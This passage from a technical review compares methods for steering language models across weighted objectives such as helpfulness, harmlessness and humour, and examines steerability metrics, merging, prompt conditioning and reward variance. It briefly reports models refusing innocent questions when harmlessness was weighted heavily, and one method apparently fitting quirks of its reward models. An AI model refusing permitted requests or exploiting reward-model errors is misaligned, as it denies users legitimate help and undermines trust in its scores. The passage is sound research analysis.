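where Jᵢ is the average score on objective i at each request and Cov is the covariance across requests. The covariances are positive when a higher weight brings a higher score. Model A's 0.79 consists of 0.775 for quality and 0.015 for following. Model B's 0.78 consists of 0.60 and 0.18, and Model C's 0.42 is 0.60 minus 0.18. Papers could easily report the two parts separately.

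A model's lowest score on any request reveals a neglected preference that an average would hide. But it is a poor measure of how closely the model follows requests, because a model that gives the same good compromise for every request can score well.

The measures also rank real models differently. When Lee and colleagues compared five methods on summaries, Panacea had the highest mean inner product, 0.670, but the lowest hypervolume and the lowest score for its worst-served request. It presumably served some preferences very well and others badly.

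Hypervolumes from different papers aren't comparable either. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, so including one poor method changes every method's hypervolume. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower values are better.

Order is easier to compare. *One Model for All* (He et al.) computes each point's angle from a fixed reference point, ranks the points by angle, and compares this ranking with the order of the requests using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a reversed order. For humour and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context had a tau of 0.78, which means that 6 of the 55 pairs of points were in the wrong order. Rewarded Soups and the paper's own prompt-conditioned method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), both had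 a tau of 1.00. But MOC had a hypervolume of 14.2 and Rewarded Soups only 6.1, so a model can follow the order of the requests perfectly and still give worse answers.

Kendall's tau ignores distance, so Models A and B would both score 1.00. He and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between points, which was 1.44 for MOC, 1.26 for Rewards-in-Context and 1.01 for Rewarded Soups. Distance and order together are a reasonable test of steerability.

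Even so, every point on these plots is an average over many questions. A model could reach the middle of the front by giving a full list of animals half the time and refusing the other half, and no measure in the table would show it.

### New weights, new objectives and new scorers

MOC trained on 11 preference vectors, so He and colleagues also tested it on four random sets of vectors it hadn't seen. Its points stayed in order and well spread, and they dominated those of Rewards-in-Context in most cases. The model had apparently learned more than 11 separate styles. But the test covered only interpolation, because the training vectors included both extremes.

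In the harder test described earlier, Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness and then requested humour and helpfulness, or the reverse. MAESTRO's range was four to five times as wide as that of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to act on preferences in the prompt, not just a mapping for one pair of objectives.

That is plausible, but both pairs include helpfulness. The humour reward model scores short replies higher, and refusals are also short. A model that had only learned to write less as the weight on helpfulness fell would therefore probably cover part of the range on either pair. A transfer test between pairs with no shared objective would be more convincing.

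In another test, Lee and colleagues took the answers that each method had already written for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front, but the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the reinforcement-learning methods on both dialogue datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models that labelled its training data rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure. This is a bit surprising, because reinforcement learning also optimises against the original reward models and might have exploited their errors at least as much.

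The new scorers also revealed a fault that affected every method. On the HH-RLHF dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The new harmlessness model penalised these refusals, but the original had rewarded them, so they counted as following the request on the original plot. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its questions are harmful and refusing is the right response.

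MAESTRO's lead was also widest on BeaverTails, which has longer prompts than HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a short line of weights has to compete with more text in a longer prompt, and that training against the reward keeps the weights effective. But the two datasets also differ in how harmful their questions are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. Adding irrelevant text to the same questions would test the explanation directly.

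### How well ordinary models follow degrees

Someone with access to a strong general-purpose model might skip the special training and ask for the right degree of each quality. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for rewriting texts. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1 using fixed formulas, so errors in a learned reward model couldn't affect the results. They typically requested changes to three of the four qualities, in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much harder to read".

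They split the error into two parts. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.3.

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.
- Side effects, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, are the part of the actual change at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the actual change. Here that is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71.

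The measure of side effects equals the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. In the example, that angle is 45 degrees.

When each model got one attempt, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the best median for side effects, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The median distance between the text a user wanted and the text the model wrote was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random choices. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly better. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

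Many side effects occurred because some qualities usually appear together. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a user wanted both qualities to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions. A preference vector often requires the model to separate qualities in the same way, for example by giving an answer that is very helpful but also brief and funny.

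More specific prompts, without the order to change nothing else, reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's miscalibration to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe. Sampling several answers and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, the model's miscalibration was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. So the small model could write suitable texts but rarely did so on the first try.

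Chang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using the distance from the target as a penalty. This experiment covered only reading difficulty and formality.

| Average error | Before training | Best of 128 attempts, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Miscalibration | 0.986 | 0.683 | 0.294 |
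| Side effects | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved calibration but did not reduce side effects. The untrained model scored well on side effects partly because it copied the original text unchanged 13 per cent of the time, and a copy has no side effects. The trained model stopped doing this.

Chang and colleagues also report that training reduced the gap in side effects between requests to move both qualities in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap narrowed mainly because side effects on same-direction requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on opposite-direction requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

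These results are only a rough guide to how a current model would handle "formality 0.7". The requests used words rather than numbers, and the models went up to GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and o3-mini, which are well behind the best now available. Newer models are probably better calibrated, since calibration tended to improve with size, but it is harder to guess whether they have fewer side effects.

The plots for preference-conditioned models also don't show side effects. A front for helpfulness and harmlessness has no axis for length or formality, so a large change in either wouldn't appear. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a measure that penalises unwanted changes, the cosine of the angle between the measured effects and the request. But the measure reduces the request to +1 for every value with a positive weight and −1 for the others. Weights of (0.9,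 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) count as the same request, so the measure can't show whether a model expressed each value to the requested degree.

### Putting the weights into the parameters

Weight conditioning avoids the problem of reading numbers, because the preference vector changes the model itself.

**Rewarded Soups.** This is the method that averages one expert per objective. If θᵢ stands for all the parameters of expert i, the merged model has the parameters

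θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Nθ_N

There is no obvious reason why an average of two neural networks should work at all. It does when the experts share a starting point and training hasn't moved them far apart, a property called linear mode connectivity. Rame and colleagues state it as a condition on every reward k, writing R_k(θ) for the average reward of a model with parameters θ:

R_k( Σ wᵢθᵢ ) ≥ Σ wᵢR_k(θᵢ)

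The condition requires the merged model to do at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the experts' scores. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the merged fronts met this condition, lying above the straight line between the experts. They also came close to the fronts of separately trained models, as measured by the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit summaries, merging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

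The weights used for merging can differ from the ones the user states. In Rame and colleagues' method, the developer can try several mixtures on sample questions and keep the one that scores best for that user. This may give better answers but requires an extra search for each preference.

Wang and colleagues introduced **Conditional Language Policy** in 2024. It also keeps one set of parameters per objective and averages them, but it trains the averages directly. Each training step samples a preference vector, builds the matching averaged model, generates a response, and updates the stored sets according to the weighted reward. The developer can keep separate copies of all the parameters, only the attention layers, or only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities. The objectives share the rest of the model.

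The averaging helps the copies specialise because, by the chain rule, each copy's update is proportional to its weight in the mixture. At weights of (0.9, 0.1), an ordinary gradient step moves the helpfulness copy nine times as far as the harmlessness copy. A prompt-conditioned model has only one set of parameters and must learn from the rewards what the numbers in the prompt mean.

**Panacea.** Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the weights into a small addition to each of the model's weight matrices. The original matrix W₀ stays fixed, and the adapted matrix is

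W = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ + s · Σᵢ wᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ

The first sum has eight terms, which capture what all preferences have in common. The second has one term per objective, made of two learned vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ, and scaled by the user's weight. The factor s, which the model learns separately for each matrix, keeps the preference terms in proportion. The learned values σⱼ were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.8 would be far larger than them. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale by hand, the fronts were much worse at every value they tried.

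### What weight conditioning costs

Memory use varies widely. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes, so three full experts take 42. Small adapters need far less. Zhong and colleagues put a typical one for a model of this size at nearly 20 million parameters, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. In Conditional Language Policy, copying only the attention layers added a fifth as much memory as full copies would, with nearly the same steerability. Panacea adds even less. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each further objective adds 8,192 numbers, or 0.05 per cent of the matrix.

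Once the parameters are mixed, the model takes no longer than usual to answer. Methods that run two models and mix their predictions for every word are slower, and Wang and colleagues found that one such method took nearly twice as long as theirs. But every new preference vector requires a new mixture of parameters, and Gupta and colleagues pointed out that this takes a lot of computing when each query has its own weights. A prompt-conditioned model can handle users with different preferences in the same batch, because only the prompts differ.

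### Why merging can miss the middle

Wang and colleagues give a small example in which mixing experts fails. It resembles the hunting question if the only possible answers were a plain list, a refusal and a list with a licence reminder. The plain list scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the list with the reminder scores 0.75 on both.

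With equal weights, the list with the reminder scores highest, at 0.75, while the plain list and the refusal each score 0.5. But an expert trained only on helpfulness always gives the plain list, and an expert trained only on harmlessness always refuses. Neither adds the reminder, so mixing their predictions can't produce it. Rewarded Soups, which mixes parameters instead, also failed when Wang and colleagues tested it on this example, while Conditional Language Policy produced the list with the reminder.

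The condition behind Rewarded Soups doesn't rule out this failure. It requires the merged model to average at least 0.5 on each objective, and a model that chooses the list or the refusal with equal probability meets this requirement.

With the penalty for moving away from the reference model, however, each ideal expert's probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β), as shown earlier. Because the weights sum to 1, taking a weighted average of the experts' log-probabilities and normalising the result gives exactly the ideal model for those weights. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to all three answers and β is 0.1. Each expert then gives the list with the reminder only 7.6 per cent of the time, but averaging their log-probabilities with equal weights produces a model that gives it 86 per cent of the time.

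This works only if the experts' small probabilities are accurate. With β at 0.01, each expert should give the reminder about once in 70 billion answers. Training would never sample it, so an expert whose probability was a thousand times too low would not be corrected. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from mixing imperfect experts. The bound grows as the experts' probabilities move apart and as the smallest probability shrinks. Merging should therefore work best when the objectives favour similar answers, but users then have less to trade off.

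Rewarded Soups shows a similar weakness between the extremes in larger experiments. Wang and colleagues tested it on summaries with three rewards and found that it was best when all the weight was on one reward, but full Conditional Language Policy was consistently better at mixed weights. Zhong and colleagues trained models to be helpful, harmless and concise. Most of the Rewarded Soups points were crowded into one corner of the plot, while Panacea's were evenly distributed.

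Training the experts on mixtures, as Bone Soups does, is one way to bring them closer together, but it is sensitive to the choice of mixture. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at some settings, including the one the Bone Soups paper recommends.

### Is the prompt the weak point?

The best evidence against prompts comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a prompt-conditioned model with the same rewards, algorithm and number of steps as Conditional Language Policy. The prompted model's front was higher than Rewarded Soups' but narrower than Conditional Language Policy's, and its points were bunched together. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries, the version of Conditional Language Policy with full copies had a win rate 11.6 percentage points higher than the prompted model's, and the version with copied attention layers had a win rate 16.5 points higher.

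But the gap depended on model size and training time. With 60 million parameters, the prompted model collapsed to a single point, but with 770 million its points were much better spread. It also needed 60,000 training steps to become steerable, while Conditional Language Policy with full copies needed 10,000. This looks more like slow learning than a fixed limit of prompts, though the prompted model was still less steerable after 90,000 steps.

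Later prompt-conditioned methods did better against weight conditioning. MO-ODPO beat Rewarded Soups in 2025, as did MOC in 2026. Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using Llama 2 7B and the BeaverTails questions. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Where the request goes | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Mean inner product, same pair | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Mean inner product, same pair |
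|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Prompt | **10.59** | **1.32** | **8.87** | **1.51** |
| Bone Soups | Parameters | 9.48 | 1.12 | 6.98 | 1.23 |
| Rewarded Soups | Parameters | 8.79 | 0.98 | 5.54 | 1.00 |
| Panacea | Parameters | 7.72 | 0.77 | 4.46 | 0.77 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt | 6.60 | 0.83 | 4.55 | 0.90 |

The top method and one of the bottom two both put numbers in the prompt, so where the request is placed can't explain the ranking. MAESTRO also stayed ahead of Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested. On summaries, the two had nearly the same hypervolume.

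In each of these papers the researchers' own method came out ahead, so the results call for some caution. Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea clearly beat Rewarded Soups on BeaverTails, with hypervolumes of 840 and 519 on a Llama 2 model of the same size (in different units). Lee and colleagues, using their own reimplementation of Panacea, found that Rewarded Soups beat it. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues tested Conditional Language Policy, so the 2024 result against prompting has not been directly retested.

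The weakness seems to come mostly from the training. When Gupta and colleagues kept the same prompt format but replaced reinforcement learning with online DPO, the model became more steerable. Lee and colleagues' transfer test also supports this, because the two models got identical prompts and differed only in their training. But prompts do seem to be a handicap for very small models and short training runs, where Conditional Language Policy learned much faster.

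The question is also open when there are more objectives. Zhong and colleagues tested Panacea with up to ten, and its lead over Rewarded Soups grew as the number increased, while MAESTRO was tested with at most three. A fair comparison would use the same algorithm to train the same model, with at least 7 billion parameters, once with the preference weights in the prompt and once with them in the parameters, and then increase the number of objectives.

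## Reward variance under a fixed preference

Pareto fronts show averages over many questions, but a user gets one answer at a time. Xie and colleagues trained a model with MO-ODPO and plotted the individual scores of its test answers under different preference vectors. The scores varied widely under the same vector and overlapped heavily between vectors. Gupta and colleagues, who designed MO-ODPO, had reported only average rewards, so their plots couldn't have shown either problem.

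How much the scores overlap depends on the gap between the averages and the spread around them. Suppose helpfulness scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under each of two requests, and the averages are 0.5 apart. Someone who saw only an answer's score could guess correctly which request produced it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the averages were 2 apart, the guess would be right 84 per cent of the time. If the averages stayed 0.5 apart but the standard deviation were halved, it would be right 69 per cent of the time.

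Some overlap is harmless. In the hunting example, the list with a licence reminder is the best answer for any helpfulness weight between 0.25 and about 0.67, so a perfect model would get identical scores at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). But overlap between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on questions like that one would be a failure.

Variance matters most to users who worry about the worst answers. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for harmlessness on 80 per cent of its answers and 0.4 on the rest. It has the same average as a model that always scores 0.8, but the operator of a children's homework site would much prefer the second model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on conditional value-at-risk, which is the average reward of the worst answers to a question, such as the worst fifth. For the worst fifth, it would be 0.4 for the first model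 and 0.8 for the second.

Xie and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's random sampling of answers during training, which they argue weakens the influence of the preference vector. Their set-up may also have contributed, since they trained only a small set of added parameters, as Lee and colleagues did when their MO-ODPO fronts collapsed.

The loss Xie and colleagues used for MO-ODPO may also differ from the original. They describe MO-ODPO as their own method without its extra term, which leaves a separate DPO loss for each objective, multiplied by that objective's weight. Gupta and colleagues instead label each pair of responses once, by weighted reward. At equal weights, the plain list of animals (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.3 for harmlessness) scores 0.60 and the refusal (0.1 and 0.9) scores 0.50, so their rule labels the list as preferred. The separate losses would push the model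 equally in opposite directions, so it would learn no preference between the two responses. If Xie and colleagues ran the version with separate losses, their finding may not fully apply to the original method.

### Variance between answers and variance between objectives

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) also penalises reward variance, but across the objectives within a single answer. If a model's answers always score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the spread across objectives is large, but there is no variance between answers. If half the answers score 0.9 on both objectives and the other half score 0.1 on both, the scores vary a lot from answer to answer, with no spread across objectives.

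Their concern is that a high score on one objective can make up for a failure on another. GDPO, which averages the normalised scores, allows this. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GDPO on medical questions, its answers scored 43.1 per cent for communication quality and only 12.3 per cent for completeness. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σⱼ exp(−k·zⱼ) )

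Here zⱼ is the answer's normalised score on objective j, M is the number of objectives, and k sets how much the lowest scores count. As k approaches zero, A approaches the plain average, and as k grows, A approaches the lowest score. When the scores are close together, A is roughly their mean minus k/2 times their variance across objectives. With k = 1, an answer that scores 0 on both of two objectives gets an advantage of 0, while one that scores 1 and −1 gets −0.43, although both average 0.

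With a 14-billion-parameter model, RVPO scored higher than GDPO on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Its best checkpoints averaged 0.254 over five training runs, compared with 0.207 for GDPO's. By the end of training, RVPO's score had fallen to 0.217 and GDPO's to 0.042. On a tool-calling task with two rewards, the methods ended up about equally accurate.

None of this makes answers to the same request more consistent, and RVPO could conflict with following a preference vector. A user who requests (0.9, 0.1) accepts uneven scores, but RVPO lowers the advantage of answers with uneven scores. Montero and colleagues didn't put preferences in the prompt, but they tried giving some criteria more weight than others. Multiplying the normalised scores by these weights reduced RVPO's final score from 0.204 to 0.078. The comparison used one training run per setting, so it is only weak evidence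 of a conflict.

### Measuring the variance between answers

Xie and colleagues measure the variance between answers with conditional reward dispersion (CRD). For each preference vector, they compute the covariance matrix of the scores of all the test answers and take its determinant. CRD is the average determinant over all the preference vectors, and a lower value is meant to indicate more stable control.

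With two objectives, the determinant is

D = v₁v₂ − c² = v₁v₂(1 − ρ²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two scores, c is their covariance and ρ their correlation. Geometrically, a larger determinant means that the scores cover a larger area when plotted.

Suppose a model answers the hunting question at equal weights and gives each of these four answers a quarter of the time:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
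|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| List with a licence reminder | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vague reply | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The variances are 0.0875 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness, and the covariance is −0.055. The determinant is therefore 0.0875 × 0.05 − 0.055², or 0.00135. It is small because the scores run from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues normalise their rewards, which gives much larger values.

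### Two weaknesses of CRD

Suppose the model drops the two middle answers and gives the plain list half the time and the refusal the other half. The variances rise to 0.16 and 0.09, and the covariance becomes −0.12. The determinant is 0.16 × 0.09 − 0.12² = 0, because the scores of only two possible answers lie on a straight line and cover no area. Judged by its CRD, the model would seem to have perfect control, even though it gives only the two extreme answers to a user who asked for an even balance.

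The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever the scores are correlated. Two objectives with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 give a determinant of 0.0975, while two uncorrelated objectives with variances of 0.4 give 0.16. The first pair looks more stable even though its scores have 2.5 times the variance. A correlation of −0.95 would give the same determinant, so conflict between objectives also lowers CRD. The rank correlation of −0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness would multiply the determinant by about 0.58.

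Adding up the variances would avoid this problem. The sum is 2 for the strongly correlated pair and 0.8 for the uncorrelated one, and in the hunting example it rises from 0.14 to 0.25 when the model stops giving the middle answers. The variance of the weighted reward would be less useful, because two opposite answers can get similar scores. At equal weights, the list scores 0.6 and the refusal 0.5.

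CRD also pools the answers to different questions. Xie and colleagues used two datasets, each with about 2,000 test questions, and some questions allow much higher scores than others. Suppose the two objectives are uncorrelated, and each score has a variance of 0.6 from differences between questions and 0.2 from differences between repeated answers to the same question. The determinant is then 0.8², or 0.64. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would still have a determinant of 0.6², or 0.36, even though its control would be as stable as possible.

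Testing every method on the same questions only partly solves this. A model that adapts its answers to each question may vary more between questions than one that refuses everything, and the model that refuses would probably have the lower CRD.

A better test would sample several answers to each question, compute the variance of each score across those answers, and average the variances over questions. Liu and colleagues also apply conditional value-at-risk to one question at a time, so differences between questions don't count as risk.

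### The baseline figures

Xie and colleagues compared the baselines on three tasks. For the safety task, they trained Alpaca-7B on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. For the assistant task, they trained Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF dialogues, first with the same two objectives and then with humour as a third. They tested 11 preference vectors with two objectives and 13 with three.

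The table gives CRD and the mean inner product (MIP), the average weighted reward under the requested weights. Higher MIP is better.

| Method | Safety: CRD | Safety: MIP | Assistant, two objectives: CRD | Assistant, two objectives: MIP | Assistant, three objectives: CRD | Assistant, three objectives: MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.21 | **0.36** | 0.01 |
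| Rewards-in-Context | 0.89 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| MO-ODPO | **0.62** | **0.82** | **0.57** | **0.64** | 0.47 | **0.27** |

Rewards-in-Context had the highest CRD on every task. MO-ODPO and Rewarded Soups were nearly tied on the two tasks with two objectives. Xie and colleagues give no error ranges, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to interpret.

Xie and colleagues normalised the rewards using the mean and variance of existing data. If a model's answers varied as much as that data, each score would have a variance of 1, and a correlation of −0.65 would give a determinant of about 0.58. Rewarded Soups and MO-ODPO had almost exactly this CRD on the two-objective assistant task, so possibly neither method made answers much more consistent than the existing data. This comparison is rough because the correlation comes from a different model and possibly different reward models.

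Rewards-in-Context's CRD of 1.05 is more surprising. The determinant of a covariance matrix can't exceed the product of the variances, so for at least one preference vector, at least one score must have varied more than in the data. This assumes the evaluation used the same normalisation as training.

The three-objective figures aren't directly comparable with the two-objective ones, because the determinant scales with the product of three variances instead of two. Taking the square root for two objectives and the cube root for three puts them on a similar scale. MO-ODPO then rises from 0.75 with two objectives to 0.78 with three, so its lower CRD of 0.47 doesn't mean that its answers became more consistent. Rewarded Soups does improve, from 0.76 to 0.71.

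### Does weak following explain the variance?

Xie and colleagues offer an explanation in their discussion of the three-objective results. Models given the preference in the prompt follow it imperfectly, and this may amplify the variance of their rewards. Rewarded Soups instead fixes the model's parameters for each preference, so the model does not have to follow a preference stated in the prompt.

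If this is the main cause, both prompt-conditioned methods should have a higher CRD than Rewarded Soups. Rewards-in-Context has a higher CRD on all three tasks, by 39, 81 and 75 per cent. MO-ODPO's CRD is 31 per cent higher on the three-objective task but slightly lower on the other two.

Those two near-ties weaken the explanation. Merged models can't misread a preference in the prompt, yet their scores varied about as much as MO-ODPO's. Most of the variation on these tasks therefore probably comes from something else, such as random sampling or differences between questions. Misreading could still add variation in MO-ODPO if another factor made the merged models more variable, but there is no sign of that in these figures.

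On every task, the two prompt-conditioned methods also differ from each other more than MO-ODPO differs from Rewarded Soups. On the two-objective assistant task, for example, the gaps are 0.48 and 0.01. Both prompt-conditioned methods put the preference in the prompt, so that can't explain the difference between them.

Differences in training are another possible explanation. Rewards-in-Context uses supervised fine-tuning on answers of widely varying quality, MO-ODPO compares pairs of the model's own answers, and Rewarded Soups normally trains its experts with reinforcement learning. Any comparison between these methods therefore varies both the training and how the model receives the preference.

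MO-ODPO had a higher MIP and a lower CRD than Rewards-in-Context on all three tasks, as one would expect if following the requested preference more closely reduced variance. But MIP also reflects general quality, so MO-ODPO may simply have produced better and more consistent answers.

The low CRD of Rewarded Soups with three objectives isn't strong evidence of good control either. Its MIP was 0.01 on normalised rewards, so its answers were about as good for the requested preferences as an average answer in the data. Merging may have produced fairly uniform answers that suited no particular preference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method did poorly on the other metrics and attribute this to the limits of averaging parameters linearly.

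Testing the explanation properly would require changing how well a model follows the preference while keeping everything else the same. None of these experiments did that, but two other studies come closer by comparing prompts with parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained models to accept a risk level, which sets how much of the low end of the reward distribution counts in training. They found that using this level to change the model's parameters gave more reliable control than writing it in the prompt. This supports the idea that prompts can be a weaker form of control, but a risk level isn't a preference vector, and the main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters.

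Karouzos and Aletras compared prompt-based and parameter-based methods, using preference vectors and the same kind of reinforcement learning for both. On a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, average helpfulness varied by 0.300 across the 11 requests when the preference was in the prompt, and by 1.931 with LambdaMix, their parameter-based method. In 20 steps that raised the weight on one objective, the average score on that objective fell five times with the prompted model and once with LambdaMix.

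This is good evidence for the first half of the explanation, that a prompted model may follow its preference vector less closely. It doesn't test the second half, that weak following increases variance, because Karouzos and Aletras report only average scores, based on one answer per question. Sampling 20 answers to each question from both models would show whether the model that follows its vector less closely also gives less consistent answers.

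## What produces the variance

Twenty answers to one question can score differently because the model sometimes fails to follow the request. But answers can also vary widely when the model follows every request as well as its training allows. The worked examples below use invented scores to separate these causes.

### Differences between questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores using a standard result, the law of total variance. For a score s on a question x, it is

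Var(s) = Var( E[s | x] ) + E( Var(s | x) )

The first term is the variance of the questions' average scores. The second is the variance in scores among repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all the questions.

Suppose a model is asked two questions, one about baking bread and one about hunting, with weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness. Its answers about bread always score 1.0 for harmlessness. Its answers about hunting score 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The total variance is 0.06, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between the two questions and 0.02 from the varying answers about hunting. The larger part is little evidence of how well the weights control the model, because there are fewer ways to cause harm when answering a question about bread.

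Both parts can be large. In one of Wang's examples, HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, averaging over many answers to each question reduced the standard error of the difference between two models from about 6 percentage points to 4. Since variance is the square of the standard error, roughly half of the original variance came from the questions and half from the varying answers. The variance of reward scores may divide differently, because HumanEval only marks each answer right or wrong.

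The same split works for covariances but not for CRD, because determinants don't add. In the earlier example, the pooled determinant is 0.64, but the two parts have determinants of 0.36 and 0.04, which sum to 0.40. So nobody can recover the two parts from a published CRD.

### Answers that suit another request

Xie and colleagues suggest that weak following amplifies variance, and a simple mixture shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks mainly for helpfulness. Answers that suit this request have an average helpfulness score of +1, but some answers are strays that suit the opposite request and average −1. Each kind has a variance of 0.25. If q is the share of strays and d the distance between the two averages, the total variance is

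0.25 + q(1 − q)d²

With 20 per cent strays, the variance is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 4, or 0.89, which is more than triple the 0.25 it would be without them. The strays also lower the average score from the requested 1 to 0.6.

| Share of stray answers | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 1.25 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 0.89 |
| 100% | −1.0 | 0.25 |

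The variance is highest when half the answers fail to follow the request, and it falls as that share rises further. A model that always does the opposite of what the user asked is as consistent as one that always does what the user asked, and so is a model that gives every user the same compromise. Failing to follow requests therefore raises the variance only if the model follows them some of the time.

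A collapsed Pareto front doesn't show how the model failed. The smallest prompted model that Wang and colleagues tested against Conditional Language Policy had nearly the same average scores for every request. It may have given the same kind of summary each time, which would make the variance low, or a wide mix of summaries that didn't depend on the weights, which would make it high.

The mixture can also produce variance between questions. Suppose the stray answers are all the answers to 20 per cent of the questions, perhaps because those questions are long and the model fails to use the weights in front of them. The total variance is still 0.89, but 0.64 of it lies between questions and 0.25 within them. Someone who looked only at repeated answers to one question would conclude that the model is consistent. So variance within questions is the right measure of consistency, but a test of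 control must also check that the average score on each question changes with the request.

### What the training objective allows

The remaining variance may come from the objective that the developer asked the model to maximise. As described earlier, reinforcement learning usually maximises the average weighted reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best possible model. For one question, the aim is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

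Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ]

where R(y) is the reward for answer y and the probabilities must sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

R(y) − β( log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the earlier formula, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β). *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to weighted rewards and extends it to other kinds of penalty.

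The formula is easiest to use on two answers at a time, because the constant of proportionality cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as

log[ π(y₁)/π(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) )/β

Suppose the only possible answers to the hunting question are a list that scores (1, 0) and a refusal that scores (0, 1), and the reference model gives each of them half the time. At weights of (0.8, 0.2), the weighted rewards are 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 1, the odds of the list are exp(0.6) to 1, so the ideal model gives the list 65 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are exp(6) to 1, or about 400 to 1.

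| Weights | Share of lists, β = 1 | Share of lists, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 55% | 88% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 65% | 99.8% |
| (1, 0) | 73% | more than 99.9% |

Every entry describes a model that does exactly what it was trained to do. With β at 1, it refuses more than a quarter of the time even when all the weight is on helpfulness. The model has processed the weights correctly, but the penalty keeps it from refusing less often, so a user would reasonably say that it follows the request poorly.

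The reference model's behaviour also affects the result. If it refuses nine times out of ten and β is 0.1, the list and the refusal become equally likely only when the helpfulness weight reaches 0.61. If β is 1, the ideal model still refuses 77 per cent of the time at (1, 0).

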